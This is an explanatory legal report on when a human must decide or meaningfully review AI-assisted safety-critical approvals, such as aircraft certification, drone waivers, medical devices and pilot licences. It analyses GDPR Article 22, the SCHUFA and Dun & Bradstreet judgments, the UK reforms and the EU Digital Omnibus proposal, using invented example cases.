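# Human review requirements for automated AI decisions in safety-critical approvals

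## What is a safety-critical approval, and which parts of it can AI do?

A safety-critical approval is official permission to market a product, fly an aircraft, carry out an operation or practise a profession, granted only if the risk is found to be acceptable. An airliner needs one before it carries passengers, a pacemaker before a surgeon implants it, and a pilot before taking the controls. The applicant is the company or person asking for the approval. The approver grants or refuses it, and may be a public authority, a certification body or an individual with legal authority to sign.

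Until recently there was little need for a rule that humans must decide approvals, because only humans could. Approvers now use AI to read, summarise and check applications, and current systems could draft an entire assessment and propose the outcome. Whether a person must still decide, and how much work that person must put in, depends on several bodies of law that legislators mostly wrote to address other problems.

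The EU's main aviation-safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, contains a usable definition. *Article 1* (2018), as published online by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines "certification" as recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", that a person, product or piece of equipment complies with the rules, followed by a certificate attesting to that compliance. The law has a separate category for declarations, in which a company states on its sole responsibility that it complies. A declaration may matter a great deal for safety, but no approver grants it, so it is outside the scope of this report.

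The American counterpart is the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019). It requires the Administrator, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to approve an aircraft design on finding that the aircraft "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum standards. Approval depends on this finding, which follows an assessment and leads to a document. AI can contribute to each of these three steps, and its use in each raises different legal questions.

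### The main kinds of approval

Design approvals have the widest reach because one decision covers every copy. For aircraft, the design approval is called a type certificate. The airworthiness rules in EASA's *Section I* (2018) require the applicant to show that the design meets its certification basis, which is the set of requirements the authority has fixed for that design, and that it has no feature that makes it unsafe to operate.

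EU law sorts medical devices into four risk classes, from class I (low risk) to class III (high risk). Depending on the class, the manufacturer may need a notified body to assess the device before putting the CE marking on it and selling it. Notified bodies are independent organisations, and many are not government departments. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify these rules, reports 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for in vitro diagnostics such as blood tests.

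In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices under two quite different standards. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, reviewers considering a 510(k) clearance ask whether a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Premarket approval instead requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. Both involve safety data, but a reviewer (or an AI tool helping one) answers a different question in each.

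Other approvals concern one physical object. An airworthiness certificate lets an individual aircraft fly. The FAA Administrator issues it on finding that the aircraft matches its type certificate and, "after inspection", is in condition for safe operation. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026), by the lawyers Inman, Fischer and colleagues, explains that the type certificate covers the design, a production certificate authorises the factory to build to that design, and the manufacturer then makes each finished aircraft available for inspection.

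The aircraft needs a further approval every time somebody works on it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025) requires authorised certifying staff to issue a certificate of release to service after any maintenance and before the next flight. EASA (2023) describes certifying staff as people who hold the appropriate licence and certify maintenance that they performed or verified. American practice is similar. According to the FAA's *Approval for Return to Service* (2022), a leaflet for private pilots, the approval consists of the signature and certificate number in the logbook. A mechanic's word that the repair is finished does not make an aircraft ready to fly, and neither does the removal of the red "Do Not Fly" sign from the controls.

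An approver can also permit an operation. For instance, a drone waiver lets an operator depart from a specified flying rule if they show that the flight will still be safe.

Lastly, some approvals are given to people. Under the EU regulation, a pilot needs both a licence and a medical certificate, and the staff who release aircraft after maintenance generally need a licence too. The file for such an approval consists largely of facts about the person, such as examination results, flying experience and eyesight. This will matter because data-protection law covers information about people, not aircraft.

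The word "clear" causes confusion because clearing an aircraft can mean certifying its design, releasing it after maintenance, or giving it an air traffic clearance, such as permission to land. eCFR's *§ 170.3 Definitions*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines an air traffic clearance as an authorisation, given to prevent collisions, to proceed under specified traffic conditions in controlled airspace. According to SKYbrary's *ATC Clearance*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, controllers issue clearances solely to speed up and separate traffic, and a clearance does not authorise anyone to break a safety rule.

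An air traffic clearance is therefore a real-time operational instruction. It involves no application file and no finding that the aircraft is sound, and a controller who clears a badly repaired aircraft for take-off has not approved the repair. Automation in control towers raises serious questions of its own, but they are different ones. (When the FDA "clears" a device, confusingly, it does grant a regulated approval.)

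### One application in six steps

Suppose that Northline, an invented company, wants to inspect a rural power line with a small drone that will fly up to 12 miles from its pilot. US rules normally require the pilot to keep such a drone in sight, so Northline needs a waiver. The FAA's guidance for applicants, *Part 107 Waivers*, describes much of the process. The AI in this example is also invented, but current systems could do everything it does.

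The first step is intake. Northline files through an FAA website, and AI could read the form, extract the altitude, weight and location, identify the rule at issue and send the file to the right specialist. A person would handle only the files that fit no category. An error at this stage delays the application without denying anyone permission.

The second step, the completeness check, looks as clerical as the first but can have more serious consequences. FAA guidance contains a long list of questions, including how the operator will keep the drone inside its planned area, how it can end the flight in an emergency, and what training the crew will have. AI could check Northline's answers against the list and write to the company about the gaps. But the FAA disapproves applications that fail to identify hazards and propose ways to reduce them, and it cancels an application if the applicant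 leaves a request for information unanswered for 30 days. Software that ran this step alone could therefore end an application before any specialist had opened it. A person is still needed to judge whether a thin answer counts as an answer, and to review any application that is about to be disapproved or cancelled.

AI has most to offer in technical assessment. The FAA's main concern is how the operation will stay safe "even in unusual circumstances". AI could check the route against airspace maps, compare the plan with earlier waivers and list hazards that Northline has missed. It could also calculate that, at a cruising speed of 30 miles an hour, flying 12 miles out and 12 miles back would take 48 minutes, which is longer than the 40-minute maximum flight time Northline has entered. A second crew might collect the drone at the far end, but Northline doesn't mention one on the form. A specialist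 then has to decide whether Northline's explanation is credible, its precautions are sufficient, and its written description matches what it will do.

This could save a lot of time. FDA officials said at a 2026 conference that staff used to spend about 50% of their time just gathering the material for a review, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). But gathering material is also how a reviewer gets to know a file, and someone who receives only a summary is less likely to come across a page that the summary left out.

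In the fourth step, the assessor recommends granting the approval, refusing it, or granting it with conditions. AI could draft the memo and suggest conditions, such as a daylight-only limit or a second crew at the far end of the line. A person should then test the draft against the evidence and consider the opposite result. It is hard for an observer to tell whether the person has done this or only edited the prose, which is much easier.

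The next step is the decision. Under eCFR's *§ 107.200 Waiver policy and requirements*, the Administrator may grant a waiver on finding that the operation can safely go ahead under the waiver's terms, and may add limitations. AI could technically do this too, by granting every application whose risk score falls below some threshold. That leaves a person to accept or reject the remaining risk and answer for the choice. Whether the law lets an authority hand that over to software is a separate question from whether the software would do it well.

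The sixth step is the signature. Software can fill in the certificate, attach an electronic signature and send it to Northline within a second of the decision. A person who signs is vouching for something, and the value of that depends on what the person knows. In Northline's case, the decision and the signature are separate acts that different officials might perform. For an aircraft coming out of maintenance, they are nearly the same act because the mechanic's signature is the approval, so removing the human signatory would also remove the human decision.

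Type certification has the same six steps on a far larger scale. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work on a new aircraft into seven phases, from the first briefing to the approval of mass production. FAA staff set the certification basis, evaluate the applicant's plans for showing compliance, inspect prototypes, oversee flight tests and determine whether the details and the whole aeroplane comply. A final board meets before the agency issues the type certificate.

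One specialist could understand everything in Northline's file, but nobody could do that for an airliner. By law, the Administrator *may* grant a waiver but *shall* issue a type certificate once the required findings are in place. Much of the decision is therefore made during the technical assessment, long before the last meeting. If AI had made most of the detailed findings, a human board at the end would be ruling on a summary of work that no person had done.

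### The approver's AI and the product's AI

Discussions of "AI in certification" often conflate two situations. In one, the approver uses AI to reach its decision. For example, pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI* reported that the FDA lets its staff use AI agents to assist with premarket reviews but has said that the agents will not make regulatory decisions. In the other, the AI is part of the product. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on such devices, in which generative AI is integral to the output or function.

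A product can contain AI without AI being used to review it, and the reverse is also possible. AI may help review the file for a steel hip joint, which contains no software, while people may do the whole review of an AI program that reads chest scans. Different people also do the human check in each case. For the scan-reading program, the approver will want to know how a radiologist can notice and correct its errors in the clinic. A good answer doesn't show whether anyone at the approver properly read the application, so both checks are needed when an FDA reviewer uses AI to examine an AI device.

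Applicants use AI too. The Skadden lawyers advise companies to run their submissions through it before filing, so the approver's software may well process text that AI has already revised.

Under Executive Order 14434, US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the FDA (2026) warns that both terms appear on its website during the change. The new name does not mean that the systems are more powerful.

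### Oversight, review and the duty to involve a person

Human oversight, the broadest term in use, covers any arrangement for people to monitor an AI system, interpret its output, override it or stop it. An engineer who watches error rates across a thousand waiver applications exercises oversight, even if they never open Northline's application.

Review concerns the individual case. In a meaningful review, a person with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome assesses the application. A formal review is a human step that has no real chance of changing the outcome. If the official responsible for Northline's waiver receives 200 AI recommendations a day, sees only the word "approve" beside each, and must write a justification only when disagreeing, the review is merely formal. The waiver is then a solely automated decision, meaning one reached without meaningful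 human involvement, even though the official's name is on it.

General assurances aren't enough to tell which of these is happening. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* quotes the FDA as saying that its staff take part at every stage of work in Elsa, the agency's internal AI tool, and that human experts verify inputs and analysis. That is fairly demanding oversight if staff do what it describes. Whether a given check amounts to meaningful review depends on what material the expert had and how long they had to examine it.

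Four bodies of law can require an approver to involve a person, and they protect different people. Data-protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, protects the data subject, the living person to whom personal data relate, against certain decisions that software makes alone. Northline's pilot can be a data subject, but Northline cannot, because it is a company. Administrative law protects applicants and others affected by a public body's decision by requiring the body that holds a power to exercise it properly. Sector safety law, including the aviation and device rules above, protects passengers, patients and people on the ground, in some cases by requiring a qualified person to make or certify the finding. AI law, chiefly the EU AI Act, protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of people whom certain AI systems could harm, partly by requiring human oversight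 of those systems.

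## What does the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions give people?

Data-protection law comes closer than any other law that bears on approvals to a general rule against leaving decisions to machines. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This does not guarantee a human decision-maker, because the article has three exceptions, and where one applies, the person can usually get human intervention only after the decision and on request.

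A hypothetical pilot, Ines, asks her national aviation authority to renew her medical certificate. The authority's software reads her eye test, heart trace and medical history, estimates her risk of becoming incapacitated in flight, and refuses the renewal. No official looks at the file before the authority sends the refusal letter.

### What counts as a solely automated decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines it broadly in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. This excludes software that merely applies a rule somebody has already set. For example, if a payment terminal rejects a type of card that the shop doesn't take, the shop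 made that decision.

By the same logic, software that rejects every applicant below the legal minimum age would not be making a decision, but software that estimates Ines's risk would. This distinction is sensible, but it comes from a British regulator. The EU text contains no express exemption for simple rules, and the EU Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly.

A decision is still "solely" automated if the only people involved designed the software or typed in Ines's blood pressure. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities warned that a controller (the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data) cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

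A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. The ICO gives the example of approving or refusing a licence or permit, and Ines's case easily qualifies. "Similarly significant" covers decisions that don't change the person's legal position but matter about as much, such as the automatic rejection of a credit application. A video service's recommendations would not normally qualify.

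The effect need not be bad. If the software wrongly renews Ines's certificate, that is as much a solely automated decision as a wrongful refusal. But she is unlikely to complain, and her passengers have no right under Article 22 because they are not the data subjects. This would be a strange design for a safety rule, but it makes sense for a rule about how organisations treat individuals.

### When the law allows one

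A controller may let software decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and the controller, EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or the data subject explicitly consents.

The contract exception is little use to an aviation authority, because a medical certificate is not a contract. Consent is also an unreliable basis. According to the GDPR's preamble, people often cannot consent freely when they deal with a public authority, and Ines needs the certificate to keep her job. An authority that wants software to decide alone will therefore usually need a law that authorises this.

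Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires that law to provide suitable safeguards but does not impose this minimum list. Under the preamble, these safeguards should include human intervention, but a preamble guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself. How much human intervention Ines can demand may therefore depend on the aviation or licensing statute.

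All these safeguards apply after the software has decided. An official who reviews the case from scratch can correct a wrongful refusal, although Ines may lose weeks of work in the meantime. But the only person entitled to contest a wrongful approval is the one who benefits from it.

The GDPR has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which it calls special categories, such as health and genetic data, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. Even when one of the three exceptions applies, the controller may not base a solely automated decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use, or the use is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. The controller must also have suitable safeguards in place. Ines's file is almost entirely health data, so this rule applies to her case. Aviation safety looks like a substantial public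 interest, but the authority would still have to point to a law that provides for the use of the data and protects her.

### A prohibition, or a right that someone must invoke?

The idea dates back at least to France's data-protection act of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiled their personality. Administrative bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

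Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained an earlier version of this rule. It applied only to processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or reliability. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, removed that limit, added explicit consent as an exception and introduced the rule on sensitive data.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 gives people a right to object to solely automated decisions or prohibits them. If it is a right to object, an authority may automate all its decisions and bring in a human only for those who ask. If it is a prohibition, the authority breaks the law with its first automated refusal, even if nobody notices.

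The wording supported the narrower reading. The article uses the word "right", and it stands in the GDPR's chapter on data subjects' rights, next to the right to object. A directive on police data that the EU adopted at the same time expressly requires member states to prohibit such decisions, so legislators could evidently have written an express prohibition into the GDPR too.

The better argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition was based on the article's structure. People subject to decisions under the contract or consent exception can demand human intervention. If the general rule gave everyone else only the same right, the exceptions would make hardly any difference. The EU's data-protection authorities adopted this view in their guidelines, and the Court of Justice agreed in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21), calling Article 22 a "prohibition in principle" that applies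 without anyone having to invoke it.

Because the rule is a prohibition, a data-protection authority can investigate automated approvals without waiting for a complaint. This matters a good deal because few applicants know how their application was decided, and someone who has just received a licence has no reason to ask.

### One body assesses, another signs

The *SCHUFA* case began after a lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. OQ asked SCHUFA for details of OQ's score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its customers made decisions about people.

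The Court rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges were mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could have sought an explanation from the bank, which generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have owed OQ nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

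Safety approvals often divide the work similarly. Suppose an outside company rates Ines's medical risk with its own software and an official at the aviation authority signs the refusal. If officials nearly always follow the rating, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the company has made a solely automated decision about her, even though an official signed the refusal. The company would then need one of the three exceptions and would have to explain the decision to her.

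The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend it to licences, though the same gap in protection would exist there. SCHUFA also ran its own scoring business, whereas a contractor that handles data purely on the authority's instructions is a "processor" under the GDPR, and the authority remains the controller that must justify the decision.

The Court also did not say how much officials must rely on a rating for "strongly" to apply. Following it in "almost all cases" is enough, but it is unclear whether the right still applies if officials depart from the rating one time in ten. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because officials may agree without checking or because the software is usually right. The company that produces the rating may not know how its clients use it, even though its own legal duties depend on that use.

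### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy, and she wanted an explanation.

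The Court held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because few people could use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. Ines might learn, for instance, that the software would have renewed her certificate if her last two blood-pressure readings had been below a certain level. She could then check those readings and contest the decision if they were wrong.

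A controller cannot refuse to explain a decision by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and determines how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR because legislators may not decide in advance how to balance those interests in every case.

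This right applies only to solely automated decisions, so a controller that can show genuine human involvement need not provide this particular explanation. That gives an approver a reason to describe its process as human-led, and a rejected applicant will find it hard to prove otherwise without the information the approver is withholding.

### Enforcement, and the parallel rule for EASA

Someone in Ines's position can complain to the national data-protection authority, sue the controller, or both. The authority can order the controller to change its process or stop using the data. It can also fine the controller for breaching data subjects' rights, up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state chooses whether its public bodies can be fined.

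Ines can also claim compensation for financial or non-material harm, but she must show that she suffered it. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a breach of the GDPR alone is not enough. The GDPR does not allow a data-protection authority to issue her certificate, so the most she can get on her application is a lawful decision, which may be another refusal.

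Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, not the GDPR, binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, including EASA. Its Article 24 is nearly identical to Article 22 of the GDPR. The main difference is that EU law can authorise a solely automated decision under Article 24, but the law of a member state cannot. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position on reforming these laws, restates the principle that courts should interpret matching provisions of the two regulations in the same way. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* should therefore guide EASA too.

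Complaints about EASA go to the European Data Protection Supervisor. It can fine an EU body that ignores its orders, but only up to €50,000 per infringement of data subjects' rights and €500,000 a year. National authorities handle most pilot licensing, so Article 22 will come up more often than Article 24 in cases like Ines's.

### The UK now permits what the EU forbids

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these articles, a solely automated decision with significant effects is lawful unless a restriction applies, whereas EU law prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies.

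Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

Article 22B contains two restrictions. One concerns sensitive data, which software may use to decide alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law.

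The other restriction concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes the law approves in advance. An organisation that relies on one to use personal data does not have to weigh the effect on the people concerned, but in return it may not take solely automated decisions on that basis.

Under Article 22C, the controller must tell people about significant decisions its software has taken about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention, and let them contest the outcome. These duties apply whatever the legal basis for the decision, even when a statute authorises it. The UK text is firmer here than the EU's, which leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by law to the authorising law. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could change the definition without a new act of Parliament.

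The practical change depends heavily on what is in the file. In the UK, the restriction on sensitive data would still cover Ines, because her medical certificate depends on her health. An application for a drone pilot's qualification may consist of little more than exam results and a record of flying hours. UK data protection law now lets software decide such an application alone without special statutory authority, provided the applicant can have a human review it afterwards. UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, since the judgment came after Brexit.

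### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission also proposed a change on 19 November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend several digital laws at once. According to the European Parliament's summary of the bill, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, it is meant to cut compliance costs while keeping the same protection of fundamental rights, and the whole package is expected to save at least €5 billion by 2029.

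The Commission's version of Article 22 is no longer worded as a right. It allows a solely automated decision with significant effects "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. It also adds to the contract exception, so that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

The Commission's case rests on legal certainty, and part of it is persuasive. "Only where" fits the Court's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition better than the present wording does. The contract exception also has a problem, because on a strict reading it would almost never apply. Given enough time and staff, a person could make almost any decision, so automation would almost never be "necessary".

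Critics say the change goes too far. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. She is a policy officer at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups that campaigned against the change.

The bill's explanation of the test supports her. A controller with several equally effective automated options would have to choose the least intrusive one. This only compares them with each other and leaves out the obvious alternative of having a person decide. Losing the word "right" seems less important, since the prohibition and the safeguards would remain.

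The rewrite would change little for public approvers, because they would rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which stays the same, rather than the one for contracts. It could matter more to a private body that certifies individuals for a fee, such as a company that examines welding inspectors. That company has a contract with each candidate and could more easily argue that automated marking and certification were necessary for the contract.

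Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, must agree to the bill. The Council seemed at first to reject the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which analysed a compromise text from early that year, EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the amendments to the structure of Article 22.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text dated 21 May, does amend Article 22. It restores the language of a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and keeps the safeguards and the rule on sensitive data. But its explanatory recital still includes the Commission's point that a decision need not be one that only software could take, so the text does not clearly abandon the looser contract test, which was the more consequential part of the proposal. The Council's June draft does the same.

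Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft. The text may still change, as members have since tabled many amendments. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy alone for its privacy *Ranking*.

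The Council settled its position on 21 October, four months after the June draft. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the current definition of personal data and added safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI. Her article does not mention automated decisions.

EU leaders called in March for agreement on all the pending simplification bills by the end of 2026, but this one will almost certainly miss that date. Parliament had still not adopted its position in late November, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Negotiations between the two institutions cannot begin until it does. Meanwhile, Article 22 applies in its original wording, as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

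## Does that right cover the approval of an aircraft or a medical device?

It usually does not. Article 22 covers Ines because the authority's decision is about her. A decision to certify an airliner or a pacemaker is about a product, and the applicant is nearly always a company. The hard cases arise when the applicant is an individual, or when the software assesses a person as part of assessing a product.

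### The argument from the text

Article 22 gives its right to "the data subject", which Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines as an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being rather than a legal person such as a company. Someone is identifiable if others can pick them out indirectly, for example from a licence number or location data.

Companies do not have the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. Recital 14, in the regulation's preamble, excludes data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. The applicant for a type certificate or device approval is normally a company, and so cannot invoke Article 22.

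The approver has to find out whether a wing is strong enough or a blood test accurate enough. Neither finding is about a person, which also suggests that no data subject is the addressee of a product approval.

"Addressee" is slightly too narrow, because SCHUFA sent its score to a bank, not to OQ, and the Court still held that such a score could be a decision about OQ. Article 22 requires a decision that has legal effects "concerning him or her" or affects the person to a similar degree. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a study of the article's 1995 predecessor, explained that deciding about someone ordinarily involves taking a stance towards them, for instance by granting or refusing their request. A better test is whether the software processes information about an identifiable person and takes a stance towards that person.

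### Airliners, pacemakers and the names in the file

Suppose a manufacturer applies to EASA for an airliner's type certificate, and software rejects the application after comparing the load calculations, fatigue tests and flight-test results with the certification basis. The refusal could cost the manufacturer billions, but neither Article 22 nor the parallel rule that binds EASA applies, because the manufacturer is not a data subject and the decision is not about anyone who is.

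The file contains personal data, including the names of the engineers who signed the test reports, and it may include test pilots' reaction times to a warning light. The Court of Justice interprets "personal data" broadly enough to cover such details, as a case about COVID-19 tests shows.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), case C-710/23, L.H. asked the Czech health ministry who had signed its contracts for COVID-19 tests and requested the certificates showing that the tests could be used in the EU. The ministry sent him the certificates but blacked out the names, signatures and positions of the people who had signed them for the companies. The Court held that a signatory's name and signature are personal data, even when they come from professional activity. Recital 14 of the GDPR did not change this, because it refers to the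 name and contact details of the company, not those of the people who act for it.

The dispute was about disclosure, so the Court had no reason to consider whether the certificates were decisions about the people who signed them. It would be odd to call them that, because a signatory has the same legal rights whether the test proves accurate or useless.

Patients also do not gain the right in Article 22 of the GDPR just because their records support an application. If a large firm seeks approval for a pacemaker, its file may include coded health records from several hundred trial participants. Article 22 requires a decision about the person, but software that analyses these records produces a conclusion about the pacemaker, not about any participant. The rest of the GDPR still applies to any personal data the file contains, so the approver must keep that data secure, and an engineer whose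 data is in the file can ask for a copy of it.

An approver could cross that line without noticing. According to the Court, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A fatigue calculation is about a wing, but if the authority's software starts to score engineers by how often their calculations fail, and then rejects anything a low-scoring engineer signs, those rejections are decisions about the engineer. Company approvals can also depend on the authority accepting a named person for a post such as safety manager. If software rejects the nominee, that is a decision about a person, even though the company made the application.

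### Sole traders and one-person companies

Northline was a company, but individuals do much of the work with drones. Marek, an invented drone pilot in Poland, wants to inspect the same kind of power line. The European counterpart of Northline's waiver is an operational authorisation from the national aviation authority. Because Marek is self-employed, he is the applicant, and the authority's answer determines what he may lawfully do.

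Article 22 very probably applies if software alone refuses Marek. The authority uses the drone's battery life to decide what he may do, so the information relates to him by its purpose and effect. The objection that the software assessed a route and a drone, not Marek, would have been stronger under the 1995 directive, which was limited to evaluations of personal aspects. The GDPR dropped that limit. The Court's main judgments on Article 22 involved credit checks and do not settle whether it applies here. The question is more arguable in the UK, because the ICO expects a decision to involve some evaluation of personal information.

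The same reasoning would help a private owner who seeks an airworthiness certificate for a home-built aeroplane. Whether the right applies therefore depends partly on whose legal position the certificate changes, and not only on whether the certificate is for a product or a person.

Now suppose Marek names a company after himself and is its only owner and employee. The Court dealt with a similar name in *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (2010), case C-92/09, after a German farming partnership objected to a public website that listed recipients of EU farm subsidies. The Court held that a legal person can claim data-protection rights against being identified in this way only in so far as its official title identifies one or more natural persons. The partnership's title did, because it contained the partners' names. The Court annulled the publication rules as they applied to natural persons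 but upheld them for legal persons.

*Schecke* is older than the GDPR, whose recital 14 excludes the names of legal persons but does not mention companies named after their owners. The 2025 judgment did not settle how to treat those companies' names, because it dealt with the names of signatories. The European Commission's advice on company data says that information about a one-person company may be personal data if it allows someone to identify a natural person.

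Even if the company's file is personal data, the refusal has its legal effect on the company, so Marek must show that it affects him to a similar degree. He can argue that it ends his livelihood just as it would if he had applied in his own name. The authority can reply that he chose to separate himself from his business, and that recital 14 would mean little if owners could claim the right when their companies cannot. His argument also has no obvious limit, since a refusal can ruin two partners or a family of six just as badly.

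Marek should have a good case if the software relied on his training and safety record, because the assessment was then about him, but probably not if it considered only the route and the drone. He would also lose protection by registering a company, even if he kept flying the same drone. A court might well try to avoid that awkward result.

### Pilots, mechanics and inspectors

Ines's medical certificate is the clearest case for Article 22, since the file, the decision and its legal effect all concern her. Her case might have been less clear before the GDPR. Bygrave thought that purely physical measurements, such as reaction speed or blood type, were unlikely by themselves to count as the "personal aspects" that the 1995 directive required.

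The right also covers a mechanic's licence, because the authority considers the mechanic's examination results and experience, and without the licence the mechanic cannot lawfully sign for the work it covers. The release to service that the mechanic later signs bears the mechanic's name but is a statement about an aircraft, so the mechanic could not object under Article 22 if software issued it instead.

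It is less certain when the stricter rule on sensitive data applies to a licence. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a general account of the law, states that it is unclear how far the rule covers ordinary data that can indicate sensitive information, as a postcode can indicate ethnicity. A two-year gap in a mechanic's work record may similarly reveal an illness. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), the Court treated a partner's name as sensitive because it could reveal a person's sexual orientation, which suggests a broad reading of the rule.

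The inspector's case shows how information about aircraft can become information about a person. Hana, also invented, inspects repairs for a maintenance company under an authorisation from the company. Its software counts the defects that other people later find in aircraft she has passed, converts the count into a score, and withdraws her authorisation when the score drops too low. Sorting the aircraft defect reports by inspector turns them into information about Hana's work, which the software uses to decide whether she may continue inspecting repairs.

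Article 22 applies to that withdrawal. The ICO says a decision can be significant because it affects someone's employment or professional standing, and Hana loses both. Even if the company could rely on her employment contract, she could still demand human intervention.

Suppose instead that the software only flags Hana as high-risk and her manager decides. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes a comparable dispute over SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The court found that submitting a risk report about someone significantly affected them, although it had no legal effect. The court did not decide whether the report met the full definition in Article 22. Under the later *SCHUFA* ruling, Hana's score may itself be the decision if her manager draws strongly on it.

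### Passengers and patients at risk

None of these cases protects the people with most to lose from a bad approval. A wrongly certified airliner can kill several hundred passengers. If Article 22 doesn't cover them but does cover the annoyance of being wrongly refused a phone contract, the rule looks badly misdirected.

Edwards and Veale (2018) illustrated this gap with self-driving cars in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. A car's software may kill a passenger or a pedestrian after processing only information on traffic and road conditions, but the GDPR covers only decisions based on personal data. They also noted that it is unclear whether a decision has to be significant to the individual or to society as a whole.

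There is a serious legal argument for a wider reading. Article 22 covers decisions that significantly affect a person, and an unsafe aircraft affects the people in it. The history of the rule also offers some support. According to Bygrave, the European Commission wanted to protect people's influence over important decisions about them. It also worried that human decision-makers might give too much weight to the results of sophisticated software, because those results look objective, and so abdicate responsibility. That danger is at least as great for an engineer assessing an airliner as for a bank clerk.

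In *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, Brkan (2018) accepted that the wording of Article 22 seems to exclude decisions about groups, but argued that the Court could treat such a decision as "a bundle of individual decisions". Otherwise, organisations could evade the prohibition by deciding about groups whenever possible. In *The law of everything*, Purtova (2018) argued that, as sensors and analytics spread, almost any information is likely to relate to someone in purpose or effect. If both are right, an airliner's approval might be a bundle of decisions about everyone who will fly on it, based on data that relate to them because the aircraft could kill them.

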